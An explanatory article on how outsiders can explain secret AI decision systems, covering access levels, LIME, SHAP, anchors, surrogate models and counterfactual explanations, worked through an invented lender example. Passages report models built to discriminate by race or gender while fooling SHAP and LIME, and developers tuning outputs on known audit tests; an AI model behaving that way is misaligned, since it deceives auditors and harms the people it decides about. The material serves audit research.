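# Explaining an AI system's decisions to outsiders while its code stays secret

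## What does it mean to explain a model from the outside, and who asks for it?

Explainability is the property of an AI system that lets a given human audience understand why the system behaves as it does. This definition closely follows the one from ISO/IEC (2025), two international bodies that set joint standards for information technology. Companies and public bodies use AI systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a place on a graduate course or a job interview, and many of them keep the systems' workings secret. Explaining such a system from the outside means finding reasons for its results without seeing those workings. An outsider can study past decisions, submit new cases and observe the results, or use whatever information the organization discloses.

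The operator is the company or public body that runs the system and is accountable for its decisions. The developer built the system and is sometimes a different firm. The affected person is the subject of a decision that the system makes or influences.

### The model and its secret parts

The core of the system is a model, a mathematical function that turns inputs into an output. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) write it as a function *f* that assigns a number to every possible input. For a yes-or-no decision, a cut-off determines which numbers mean yes and which mean no.

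An invented lender shows the parts. It scores each applicant by the formula

score = 2 × income in thousand euros − 15 × missed payments + 3 × years at address

and approves at 60 or more. An applicant with an income of €30,000, two missed payments and five years at the same address scores 60 − 30 + 15 = 45, and the lender refuses the loan. The applicant sees only the refusal. The score, the formula, the cut-off and even the list of inputs stay with the lender.

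The code is the program that reads the application, does the arithmetic and sends the letter. The weights are the numbers 2, −15 and 3. In a machine-learning model, a training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them until the outputs fit a body of past cases, called the training data. For a lender, these would be earlier borrowers and whether they repaid. The threshold is 60. *Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024) places the setting of thresholds in a separate stage after the choice of the model, so an operator can change who gets a loan without changing the model. Real systems have more such stages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes a hiring tool that first sorts applicants into job categories, then scores them between 0 and 1 with a program for that category, and only then applies a threshold. Someone who examined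 only the scoring step would not notice if the first step had put an applicant in the wrong category.

The applicant could check the lender's rule by hand if it were not secret. Most learned models would be hard to understand even if they were disclosed. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small neural network, a model made of many simple connected units, to predict law students' first-year grades from three inputs. The network had 941 weights, and a printout of them would explain little to a student. Operators of large models have the same trouble understanding their own systems, so they also use methods designed for outsiders.

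### Degrees of access

Someone who can only read a system's past decisions is in the weakest position to study it. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, relies mainly on this kind of evidence. It bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has compared the tool's results by sex and by race or ethnicity. Cen and Alur report that the city's rules direct the auditor to use records from actual use and allow invented test cases only where those records are too few. Such records cover only the people who applied. If no one with a high income and four missed payments ever applied to the lender, its records don't show how the system would decide that case.

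Outsiders who cannot see the code can still use black-box access, which lets them submit inputs and see outputs, but nothing else. Each input they submit is called a query. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car, whereas an auditor who also has the weights can inspect every component. How much outsiders learn from a query depends on what the operator returns. A reply of "45" is much more informative than "refused", because anyone who knows the threshold can also work out the distance to approval.

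The terms for access beyond queries are less settled. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define grey-box access as a limited view of the model's interior, for example the probabilities it assigns to its possible answers. White-box access covers the weights and every intermediate calculation, and lets the auditor retrain the model. They put source code, documentation, training data and the results of the developer's own tests in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI systems after something has gone wrong, defines the terms differently. Its white-box investigator has the training data as well as the weights, while its grey-box investigator has the running system's logs and configuration but not the weights. A statement that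 an auditor had "white-box access" is therefore incomplete unless it lists the files the auditor had.

Koshiyama and colleagues prefer a scale of seven levels, from indirect observation of the development process to full disclosure. They say credit scoring typically falls at the fourth, where the auditor sees inputs, predictions and actual outcomes. At that level, the auditor could check whether the lender's applicants who scored 70 repaid more often than those who scored 60, without knowing the formula.

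Researchers disagree about how much an auditor can learn from queries alone. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because a query tests the model in use, while the same training data or method can produce many models that behave differently. Casper and colleagues answer that there are far too many possible inputs to try, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the fault. The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, because Cen and Alur call black-box access a minimum and concede that it cannot reveal a developer's intentions, which matter in much of US law.

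### Local, global and post-hoc explanation

A local explanation covers one decision, such as why this applicant scored 45. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs, for example, that each missed payment lowers any applicant's score by 15 points. The two are nearly the same for the lender's model, because a missed payment lowers every applicant's score by the same amount. In a more complicated model, a missed payment might lower the score a lot for applicants with low incomes and not at all for those with high incomes, so an accurate explanation of one refusal could mislead the next applicant.

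Some models need no separate explanation. *Explaining the Black Box* (de Streel, Bibal and colleagues, 2020), an issue paper on European law, counts as interpretable those with simple formulas, such as the lender's, and those that can be drawn as a tree of yes-or-no questions. If the developer did not build the model to be readable, a separate method can compute an explanation after the decision, which is called post-hoc explanation. In the notation of Günther and colleagues, a local post-hoc method takes the function *f* and one input *x*₀ and returns an explanation of *f* at *x*₀. Post-hoc explanation works on any model, so the developer doesn't have to give up accuracy to make the model readable. But because the explanation is separate from the model, it can misdescribe what the model does.

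An operator with full access to the model can produce an explanation and send it to an applicant, who must then trust that it is accurate. Some methods need only queries to the model, so an outsider can run them too.

### Who asks, and for what

Wachter and colleagues begin with the affected person and set out three aims for an explanation: to understand why the operator reached the decision, to gain grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change to get a better result in future. The refused applicant may have all three. Learning that missed payments lowered the score helps the applicant understand the refusal. To contest it, the applicant needs the data the lender used, since a clerk may have entered one missed payment twice. To get a better result next time, the applicant needs to know what, unlike the missed payments, can still change, such as adding another year at the same address.

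Wachter and colleagues hold that none of the three aims depends on explaining the system's internal logic. This is convincing for the third aim. For the second, it seems right when the dispute is about the data but less so when it is about the rule, because an applicant who suspects that the formula itself is unlawful will not find proof in a single case file.

Part of what affected people ask for has little to do with the model. In draft guidance from December 2019, summarised by de Streel and colleagues, the British data protection authority distinguished six kinds of explanation. Only the "rationale" explanation gives the reasons for a decision. The other five cover who is responsible and whom to ask for a human review, the data, the steps taken for fairness, the steps taken for safety and accuracy, and the effects on the person and on society. A lender could give an applicant the name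 of a reviewer without disclosing anything about its formula.

A business customer has a different problem. If the lender bought its model from a developer, it is the operator and must answer for each refusal, although it may know hardly more about the formula than its applicants do. *AI Forensics* treats the firm that deploys somebody else's model as the typical holder of grey-box access. Such a firm must decide how far to rely on the system, a purpose that ISO/IEC also list for users. For that, it needs more than an explanation of one refusal. It needs to know how often the model errs on the kind of people who apply to this lender, and whether the errors affect some groups more than others.

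A regulator must judge whether the system is lawful, and single cases again reveal little about that. The lender's formula has no input for ethnic origin, but recent immigrants will tend to have few years at their address, so the three points a year could put them at a disadvantage as a group even if every refusal letter were accurate. Wachter and colleagues advocate individual explanations, but they expect large-scale statistical analysis to be better at uncovering systematic bias. Regulators often have poor access, however. In *AI Forensics*, the typical black-box investigator is an outside regulator or response team that arrives after the event and depends on the model's owner for anything further.

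### Why operators keep models secret

The reason that operators plead most formally is the trade secret. Article 2 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets three conditions, all of which the information must meet:

- It is secret, in the sense that people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it.
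- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The first condition applies to information "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". The particular combination 2, −15 and 3 can therefore qualify, even though every bank knows that income and missed payments matter to credit. The lender would have to show that it benefits from rivals not knowing those numbers, and that it had taken steps to protect them, such as restricting access to the file and binding its staff to confidentiality.

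Article 3 of the European Union's trade-secrets directive allows a person to learn a secret by observing, studying or testing a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession, provided no valid legal duty forbids it. A developer can create such a duty through a licence that forbids the customer to probe the model or pass on what it learns, and under Article 4 it is unlawful to use or disclose the secret in breach of that licence. A lender that bought its model may therefore be unable to explain it to an applicant, even if it wants to. Developers also worry about how much of a hidden model a patient tester could copy through queries.

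Copyright also protects software by restricting copying of the program. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people access to data about themselves. According to recital 63, this access should not adversely affect trade secrets or the copyright in software, but these considerations should not lead to a refusal of all information. The Court of Justice of the European Union quoted the passage in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a secret credit score.

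Operators also fear gaming, in which people who know the rule tailor their answers to it. De Streel and colleagues cite a 2019 EU regulation that requires online marketplaces and search engines to state the main factors in their rankings but exempts them from disclosing anything that would, with reasonable certainty, let someone manipulate search results to consumers' harm. Some inputs are easier to game than others. An applicant might overstate the years at an address if the lender never checks them. Missed payments are harder to hide, and an applicant who pays on time to avoid losing 15 points is doing what the lender wants.

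Privacy is a much stronger reason to withhold training data, which consists of other people's financial histories, than to withhold a threshold. For the most advanced models, security is also a concern. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that giving auditors deeper access could expose valuable intellectual property, or assets critical to national security, to leaks, theft or sabotage. It recommends secure channels and legal safeguards for that access.

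### What published code leaves out

If outsiders demand the operator's code, publishing it may be enough to explain a rule that a programmer wrote by hand. A learned model's code often contains only general instructions, and the rule lies in the weights. Suppose the lender released a program that multiplies three inputs by three stored numbers, adds the results and compares the sum with a fourth stored number. The applicant would learn which facts count, but without the stored numbers would not learn whether five years at an address outweigh a missed payment. Cen and Alur point out that two neural networks with an identical "skeleton", the architecture without its weights, can behave very differently.

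On 20 January 2026, the social network X announced a new release of the code behind its recommendations, according to *X's algorithm source code drops* by the trade outlet PPC Land. X states in the accompanying documentation that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb. A large neural network derived from its Grok language model now predicts how likely a user is to engage with each post, and a weighted combination of these predictions ranks the feed. Whether one post outranks another therefore depends mostly on what the network learned from users' past behaviour. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI doubted that publishing part of the code would bring clarity, partly because Grok's role in ranking posts was unclear.

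Code and design documents can still show things that queries would hardly reveal. An earlier release by the same company showed that the feed drew half its posts from accounts the user followed and half from elsewhere. Cen and Alur also recall that around 2017 one of the objectives in Facebook's feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". Facebook's data scientists later found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of the fivefold weighting from a whistleblower in 2021, but an auditor with access to the training procedure could have read it directly and asked Facebook to justify it.

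## How can changing the inputs show which of them matter?

Someone with black-box access can submit a case, change an input and see whether the output changes. Such a change is called a perturbation. Suppose the refused applicant could resubmit as often as they liked, and the lender returned the score each time. Raising the income from €30,000 to €31,000, while keeping the two missed payments and five years at the address fixed, raises the score from 45 to 47. Each further €1,000 adds another two points. Having one fewer missed payment, with income and time at the address fixed, adds 15 points.

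If the lender returns only "approved" or "refused", the same experiment is much slower. The answer stays "refused" as the income rises, then changes to "approved" at €37,500. The applicant learns that income matters, but not how much each extra €1,000 counts toward approval.

Changing one input at a time also fails when inputs can substitute for each other. Suppose another lender approves anyone who has either a guarantor or €10,000 in savings. If an applicant has both, taking away either one leaves the approval in place, so neither seems to matter.

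### From one person's curve to an average

A tester can plot one applicant's score against income, keeping everything else fixed, and repeat this for many other applicants. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues called the results "individual conditional expectation" curves in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013). Averaging the curves produces a partial dependence plot, an older tool that gives a global explanation of one input.

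Goldstein and colleagues introduced the separate curves because the average can hide effects on individuals. Suppose a model adds three points to a tenant's score for each year at the address and subtracts three from a homeowner's, and half the applicants are tenants. The average curve is flat, so a reader would conclude that time at the address has no effect on anyone.

### LIME: a straight line near one case

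Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method that changes many inputs at once. They called it LIME, for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It works on any model that answers queries, in four steps:

1. Describe the case in terms a person can read, such as which words a text contains.
2. Generate thousands of random variants of the case and query the model on each.
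3. Give each variant *z* a weight π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original case and σ is a width that the tester sets. Near variants count for a lot and distant ones for almost nothing.
4. Fit a linear formula *g*, limited to a handful of inputs, that makes the sum of π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² as small as possible.

The formula *g* is a surrogate model, which is a simple, readable model fitted to imitate the outputs of a hidden one. Its coefficients form a feature attribution, a list of numbers that measure how much each input contributed to one output.

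Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a program that classified newsgroup posts as "Christianity" or "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on unseen posts. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". The accuracy figure did not reveal this, but anyone reading the explanation would see at once that the program had learned a quirk of the data.

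The method's inventors acknowledged its limits. If the model's output curves sharply even close to the case, no straight line describes it well, although the tester can measure and report how badly the line fits. The tester also has to choose the width σ by judgement, and a different width can produce a different line.

LIME would recover the weights 2, −15 and 3 if it were applied directly to the lender's three numbers. It would return the same weights for every applicant, because they are the slopes of the formula. An applicant who asks why their score is low also needs to know how their income, payments and address compare with other people's.

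### SHAP: contributions measured from a baseline

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which makes that comparison. SHAP starts from a baseline output, usually the average over a group of people, and divides the difference between that output and the applicant's among the inputs. It does this using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members.

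The calculation needs a value for every partial description of the applicant. Let *J* be a set of inputs. In the version most used in practice, *v*(*J*) is the model's average output when the inputs in *J* keep the applicant's values and all the others take the values of people in the baseline group. With *d* inputs in total, the contribution of input *j* is

Φ_*j* = Σ [ |*J*|! (*d* − |*J*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*J* with *j* added) − *v*(*J*) ]

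where the sum runs over every set *J* that leaves out *j*. The second bracket is the change in output on revealing input *j* when the inputs in *J* are already known. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of revealing the inputs in which exactly those in *J* come before *j*. The contribution is thus the average change over all orders.

The lender's baseline is an average applicant with an income of €40,000, one missed payment and five years at the address, who scores 80. Revealing the refused applicant's income lowers the score from 80 to 60 if it is revealed first, and from 65 to 45 if it is revealed after the missed payments. The drop is 20 points in any order, so income contributes −20. For a formula that is a weighted sum, Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut in which each input's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline's.

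The order in which inputs are added matters only when they interact. Suppose the lender took off another 12 points from anyone who had both an income below €35,000 and at least two missed payments. Whichever of the two facts came second would trigger the penalty, and SHAP would attribute six points to each.

The table compares the refused applicant with the average applicant and with a typical approved one. A few high earners pull up the average income, so the typical approved applicant's income can be below it.

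| | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Contribution | Typical approved applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousand euros) | 30 | 40 | −20 | 32 | −4 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 1 | −15 | 0 | −30 |
| Years at address | 5 | 5 | 0 | 9 | −12 |
| Score | 45 | 80 | −35 | 91 | −46 |

Both columns of contributions add up exactly (80 − 35 = 45 and 91 − 46 = 45), but the main reason for the refusal is income in one and missed payments in the other. The formula, the applicant and the method are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of baseline. One column explains why the applicant scored below the average, and the other explains why the applicant scored below someone who got the loan. An applicant whose letter gives only "the main reason" can't tell which comparison the lender made.

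Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attribution that meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the output, an absent input must get a contribution of zero, and if a change to the model increases an input's effect, that input's contribution must not shrink. The proof takes the treatment of missing inputs as given, so it does not establish which baseline to use. Günther and colleagues ask whether even exact SHAP values let a recipient infer how a complex model treats other cases.

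American lenders face this choice of baseline whenever they write a refusal notice. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on one of its rules, lets a lender with a scoring system name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those at or slightly above the passing score. Suppose the people who barely pass average €36,000, one missed payment and one year at the address, which gives them a score of 60. Measured against them, our applicant's contributions become −12, −15 and +12, so the five years at the address now count in the applicant's favour.

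A tester who sees only decisions can run the same calculation with 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. With the average applicant as the baseline, the lower income alone gives a score of exactly 60 and the extra missed payment alone gives 65, both approvals. Only the two together produce a refusal, so the calculation attributes half of it to each. With the typical approved applicant as the baseline, it attributes two-thirds to missed payments and a sixth each to income and address. The ranking can therefore depend on whether the operator returns scores or decisions, as well as on the baseline.

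### Anchors: a rule that holds the result in place

An attribution leaves the reader to guess which other people it applies to. To fix this, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replaced the list of numbers with an if-then rule. For the refused applicant, it might read: "If the income is €30,000 or less and there are two or more missed payments, the lender refuses." Two quantities describe such a rule:

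- Coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy the rule. If eight applicants in a hundred do, the coverage is 8%.
- Precision is the share of the covered cases that get the same result as the original one. Under this rule, only people with at least ten years at their address can still reach 60 points. If they make up 4% of those covered and all get their loans, the precision is 96%.

Ribeiro and colleagues set the required precision at 95% in their examples and looked for the rule with the widest coverage that met it. The search starts from an empty rule that covers everyone. It adds one condition at a time, draws random cases that satisfy each candidate rule, and queries the model on them. *MAnchors* (2025), which proposes a way to speed up the search, describes the rule as moving from general to specific, with coverage falling and precision rising. Adding "and at most nine years at the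 address" to the lender's rule raises its precision to 100%, but the rule then covers fewer people.

On data from Lending Club, an online loan platform, one such rule predicted a bad loan for any borrower with a credit score of 649 or less. Simulated readers who applied anchors to new loans predicted the model's answer correctly at least 96% of the time, against 77% to 80% for those who applied LIME's formula to every loan. But the anchors applied to only 17% to 29% of the loans.

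In a study with 26 students, the advantage of anchors over LIME varied between models. After seeing one explanation of a model that predicted people's earnings, students with an anchor got every prediction they made about its output right, while those with LIME got 68% right. But the anchor group made far fewer predictions, and for a model that predicted reoffending, both groups got about 98% right.

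Anchors work worst for cases close to the model's dividing line. For one man whom the earnings model placed just above that line, the rule needed nine conditions, including his occupation and marital status, so it applied to hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME may be more useful in such cases. A narrowly refused applicant is also close to the line, and has more reason than most to want an explanation.

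### Access and cost

These methods don't need the weights, but they all need many queries. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual defaults for SHAP and LIME.

| Method | What the tester needs besides queries | Queries for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Curve for one input | Nothing | One for each value tried |
| Partial dependence plot | A sample of people | Values tried × people sampled; 20 values and 100 people make 2,000 |
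| LIME | A measure of distance between cases | 5,000 by default |
| SHAP | Baseline cases | 500 by default |
| Anchors | A source of realistic variants | No fixed number; sampling stops once the precision is certain enough |

SHAP approximates by default, because an exact calculation has to cover every set of inputs and average each one over the baseline group. The lender's three inputs form only eight sets, but thirty inputs would form more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee reduce the computation by sampling the sets and fitting a weighted linear formula to the results, much as LIME does.

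Anchors need only the decision, while LIME and SHAP work better with a score. An outsider without the lender's records must also invent the baseline applicants, and that choice partly determines which reason ranks highest.

### Combinations that never occur

Perturbation treats inputs as though they could vary separately. Suppose the lender also recorded age. If a tester sets the years at the address to 30 and leaves the age at 22, the inputs describe an applicant who couldn't exist. A learned model will still return a score, but that score could be almost anything because no case in the training data constrained it.

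In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) showed that partial dependence plots can be unreliable when inputs are correlated, as they usually are in data about people. He proposed an alternative, accumulated local effects, which changes an input only by small amounts. For example, the tester takes the people whose actual income is between €30,000 and €32,000, queries the model for each of them with income set to each end of that range, and averages the differences. Adding up these averages across successive ranges gives the curve.

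SHAP can also test unrealistic inputs, and the version that avoids them can assign influence to inputs the model ignores. Suppose the lender also records years in the current job, which always equal years at the address in its data, but its formula gives them no weight. Measured from the typical approved applicant, the usual version of SHAP correctly gives the address −12 and the job 0. To calculate this, it runs the model on people with five years at the address and nine in the job, a combination that never occurs in the data. A conditional version avoids such combinations by filling in missing inputs only from people who match the known ones. But because each input then reveals the other, it splits the −12 evenly and gives the job −6, even though the formula ignores it.

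*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) describes this dilemma for global measures of importance. The usual versions extrapolate far outside the data, and the conditional ones can substantially understate the importance of correlated inputs. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional average and then assumed independent inputs to make it easier to compute, so the name "SHAP" alone in a report may refer to either version.

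### When outsiders cannot submit queries

A refused applicant cannot file 500 loan applications to find out why one was refused. Many auditors cannot test the system either, and have only a record of past inputs and results. A common workaround is to train a surrogate model on this record and query that instead. This kind of surrogate need not be readable, since the auditor then explains it with SHAP or LIME.

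The Markup, an American news organisation, used this approach to study how Amazon ranks products. Its journalists collected pairs of products from search results and trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict which of the two Amazon had placed first. According to SHAP, the forest relied most on whether the product was an Amazon brand, and next on its reviews.

Rawal and colleagues repeated the audit in 2026 with four other surrogates trained on the same data. All five surrogates were about equally accurate, picking the right product in 69% to 72% of test cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The Amazon brand remained the most important input for every surrogate, but the order of the inputs below it varied by surrogate with both SHAP and LIME.

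The surrogates also weighted the inputs very differently. The Markup's forest put 85% of the importance on the brand. A forest with standard settings put 26% on the brand, 25% on reviews and 23% on a column of random noise. The most accurate of the five used only the brand. Because such different surrogates fit the record about equally well, Amazon could reasonably dispute any finding about the inputs ranked below the brand, but the finding about its own brands is much harder to dismiss.

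Rule of Thumb, the method that Rawal and colleagues propose instead, drops the question of how the output would move if an input changed. It measures how far learning an input's value should shift a guess about the decision. For any set of known inputs, it approximates the system's decision *C*(*x*) by

*C*(*x*) ≈ *F*( *G* + sum of *f*_*j*(*x*_*j*) over the known inputs )

Here *G* is the best guess when nothing is known about a person, each *f*_*j* is a function learned for one input, and *F* turns the sum into a probability. During training, the program hides a random selection of inputs at each step, so the sum must be a reasonable guess whichever inputs are known. The value of *f*_*j* for a particular person is the importance of that input in their case. Fitting the functions uses only past cases and requires no queries.

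On the Amazon data, Rule of Thumb also put the brand first, often followed by whether Amazon itself was the seller. Two of Rawal and colleagues' own surrogates, both logistic regressions, gave "sold by Amazon" their second-largest weight, so the paper overstates its case in saying that the surrogates had hidden the seller's importance. Rule of Thumb is also a surrogate in the sense used here, despite the paper's claim that it needs none, because it is a simple formula fitted to Amazon's decisions. It does remove one source of error, because nobody has to run SHAP on top of it, but a different formula fitted to the same record might still rank the inputs differently.

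An input can also predict a decision without influencing it. For example, Rule of Thumb could give weight to immigration status merely because newcomers have lived at their address for only a few years. That would be useful to a regulator looking for disadvantaged groups but would mislead an applicant looking for something to change. The two approaches can even disagree about direction. For a 30-year-old in a diabetes model, age raised the predicted risk according to SHAP but lowered it according to Rule of Thumb.

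Working only from real cases, as Rule of Thumb does, protects against one kind of deception. Rawal and colleagues ran ten tests with models that decided by race or gender on real cases but not on the artificial cases that SHAP or LIME generates. Rule of Thumb ranked the sensitive trait first for at least 89% of people in every test. The method that each model was built to fool ranked it first for at most 5%, except in one test, where SHAP reached 35%.

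Rawal and colleagues think their method could be useful under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI systems. They read Article 74(12) as giving the supervising authorities access to a system's datasets but normally no way to submit new cases.

### Ratings against the EU AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul rated ten explanation methods against the EU AI Act in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (April 2026). They scored each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, grouped under faithfulness, robustness and complexity. A faithful explanation reports what actually drove the output, and a robust one stays the same when the case changes trivially. They then weighted the properties by how strongly each provision of the Act seemed to demand them, giving a total between 0 and 1.

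SHAP came first for every provision they examined:

- Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring, a right to a clear and meaningful explanation. SHAP scored 0.80 and anchors came second with 0.68.
- Articles 13 and 14 concern instructions for the system's users and human oversight. SHAP scored 0.84.
- Article 11 requires technical documentation of the whole system. SHAP scored 0.76. Anchors and LIME were not eligible, because they explain single cases.

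LIME never ranked in the top three. It got the lowest mark for stability because its random sampling can give a different explanation on each run. The same formula gives it a score of 0.40 for Article 86. Partial dependence plots did well on documentation but were not eligible under Article 86 because they describe applicants in general.

These totals depend on judgement. ChatGPT produced the initial scores, and Sovrano and colleagues revised all of them after reviewing the literature. They say that the scores are meaningful only relative to one another and that the totals don't prove compliance. The rankings held when they shifted the legal weights by up to 0.2, but that check did not vary the underlying scores.

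Some of SHAP's scores seem too high. Its top marks for faithfulness apply to exact values, which are rarely practical to compute for models with many inputs. It also got 4 out of 5 for resisting manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with the tests by Rawal and colleagues, where it missed the sensitive trait for most people in every test. None of the seven properties covers the choice of baseline, so a lender could use the top-rated method and still choose whether to blame income or missed payments.

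## How can a refused person be told what would have changed the result?

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different result. Wachter and colleagues proposed this kind of explanation in 2017. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 a year and explains that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. An applicant who learns only that income contributed −20 points doesn't know what income would have been enough.

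In a counterfactual explanation, the operator reports the applicant's score and the input values that led to it. It then gives different values for some inputs and the score the model would have produced with the others unchanged. The explanation describes only the model, so a higher income could raise the score without making the applicant more likely to repay. *The Right to Explanation of Automated Decisions under the GDPR* (Palazzo, 2025) reports that the Court of Justice, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, accepted this method as one possible way to explain a complex algorithm's output.

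### Searching for the smallest change

Almost any refusal would turn into an approval at an income of a million euros, but that is no help to the applicant. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for an altered case *x*′ that reaches the desired output while staying as close as possible to the real case *x*. Their search makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

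Here *f*(*x*′) is the model's output for the altered case, *y*′ is the target output, and *d* is the distance between the original and altered cases. The number λ sets how much a missed target counts. The operator solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to the target.

The distance needs a common scale, because euros and missed payments are different units. Wachter and colleagues suggest

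*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*_*k* − *x*′_*k*| / MAD_*k*

where the sum runs over all inputs *k*. MAD stands for median absolute deviation: find the median of an input over a group of people, measure how far each person is from it, and take the median of those gaps. An extra €1,000 then counts for less where incomes vary widely, and a few very high earners barely affect the scale.

This distance also favours changing few inputs. Suppose the deviations among the lender's applicants are €10,000, one missed payment and four years at the address. One unit of distance is then worth 20 points through income, 15 through missed payments and 12 through the address. The refused applicant needs 15 more points, and the shortest distance that gains them is a change in income alone. If the distance were calculated by squaring each difference, small changes in several inputs would add up to a shorter distance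 than one large change. The nearest approved applicant would then have €3,900 more income, 0.29 fewer missed payments and eleven more months at the address.

Wachter and colleagues use the software that trains neural networks to search for a change that would have altered the result, adjusting the input while keeping the weights fixed. The software relies on gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. Computing gradients directly requires the weights, so in practice the operator runs the search.

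An outsider who can only query the model has to search by trial and error. One method, Growing Spheres, generates random variants of the case at increasing distances from it until the model approves one. As *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023) describes it, the method then picks the approved variant with the lowest sum of distance and a penalty for each input changed. Genetic algorithms instead keep the most promising variants, recombine them and try again. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) compared several such searches and notes that none guarantees finding the nearest counterfactual. An outsider can therefore find a change that works without knowing whether a smaller one exists.

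### The law-school experiment

Wachter and colleagues tested their method on the small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and law school entrance exam score. For five students, they searched for the change that would have given an average predicted grade. The network stored race as 0 for white and 1 for Black, but the search at first proposed values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They then ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the result closer to the student's actual data.

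The answers depended heavily on the distance measure, as two of the students show:

| Distance measure | Black student with grades of 3.3 and exam score of 28.0 | White student with grades of 2.7 and exam score of 18.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared differences, no common scale | Grades 5.3, exam 28.9, white | Grades 8.4, exam 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled by spread | Grades 3.4, exam 33.4, white | Grades 2.9, exam 34.1 |
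| Plain differences divided by MAD | Exam 33.5, white | Exam 34.9 |

When the variables were not put on a common scale, the search mostly changed the grades, because their numbers are small, and it proposed values that no student could have. With the recommended measure, the search changed only the exam score and, for some students, race.

Two of the five students were Black, and under every distance measure, both of their counterfactuals changed their race to white. The measures penalize unnecessary changes, so the search would not have changed race unless doing so helped to reach the target. This is good evidence that the network's predictions for these two students depended on race. The result was unsurprising because models trained on this dataset tend to be biased against Black students, which is why fairness researchers use it.

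The counterfactuals for the three white students never mentioned race, although the same network scored them. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that leaves out a trait does not show that the trait was irrelevant. A counterfactual that includes race doesn't prove unlawful discrimination either, because the law may allow a justification. It also doesn't measure the size of race's effect. The counterfactual for the Black student in the table changed both race and the exam score, so it doesn't show how many exam points race was worth.

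### Three true answers to one refusal

The lender could truthfully tell the refused applicant any of the following:

- "You would have got the loan with an income of €37,500."
- "You would have got the loan with one missed payment instead of two."
- "You would have got the loan with ten years at your address instead of five."

Each change adds exactly 15 points and brings the score to 60. Combinations work too, such as €6,000 more income and one more year at the address. A rule that sends the nearest counterfactual seems to settle the choice, but the result depends on the scale:

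| Change | Distance if the MAD of income is €10,000 | Distance if the MAD of income is €5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €37,500 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| One missed payment | 1 | 1 |
| Ten years at the address | 1.25 | 1.25 |

If the lender's other applicants had more similar incomes, the same person would hear about missed payments instead of income. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, call such scaling somewhat arbitrary. The spread of incomes among other applicants doesn't measure how hard it is for this applicant to earn more.

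Choosing which change to mention also gives the operator power. If a lender's address rule may disadvantage recent immigrants, the lender could avoid complaints by mentioning income every time, and no applicant would learn that the address counts. Barocas and colleagues add that lenders also set interest rates, so a lender could tell an applicant what would lead to an expensive loan, and the applicant might never learn what would have led to a cheaper one. The researchers want the law to make operators disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest exploring a duty for operators to act in the recipient's interest, like the one lawyers owe their clients.

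Wachter and colleagues propose sending a varied set of counterfactuals. Our applicant could then pick the most convenient change, but the three answers together would also reveal how the lender weighs the inputs against one another.

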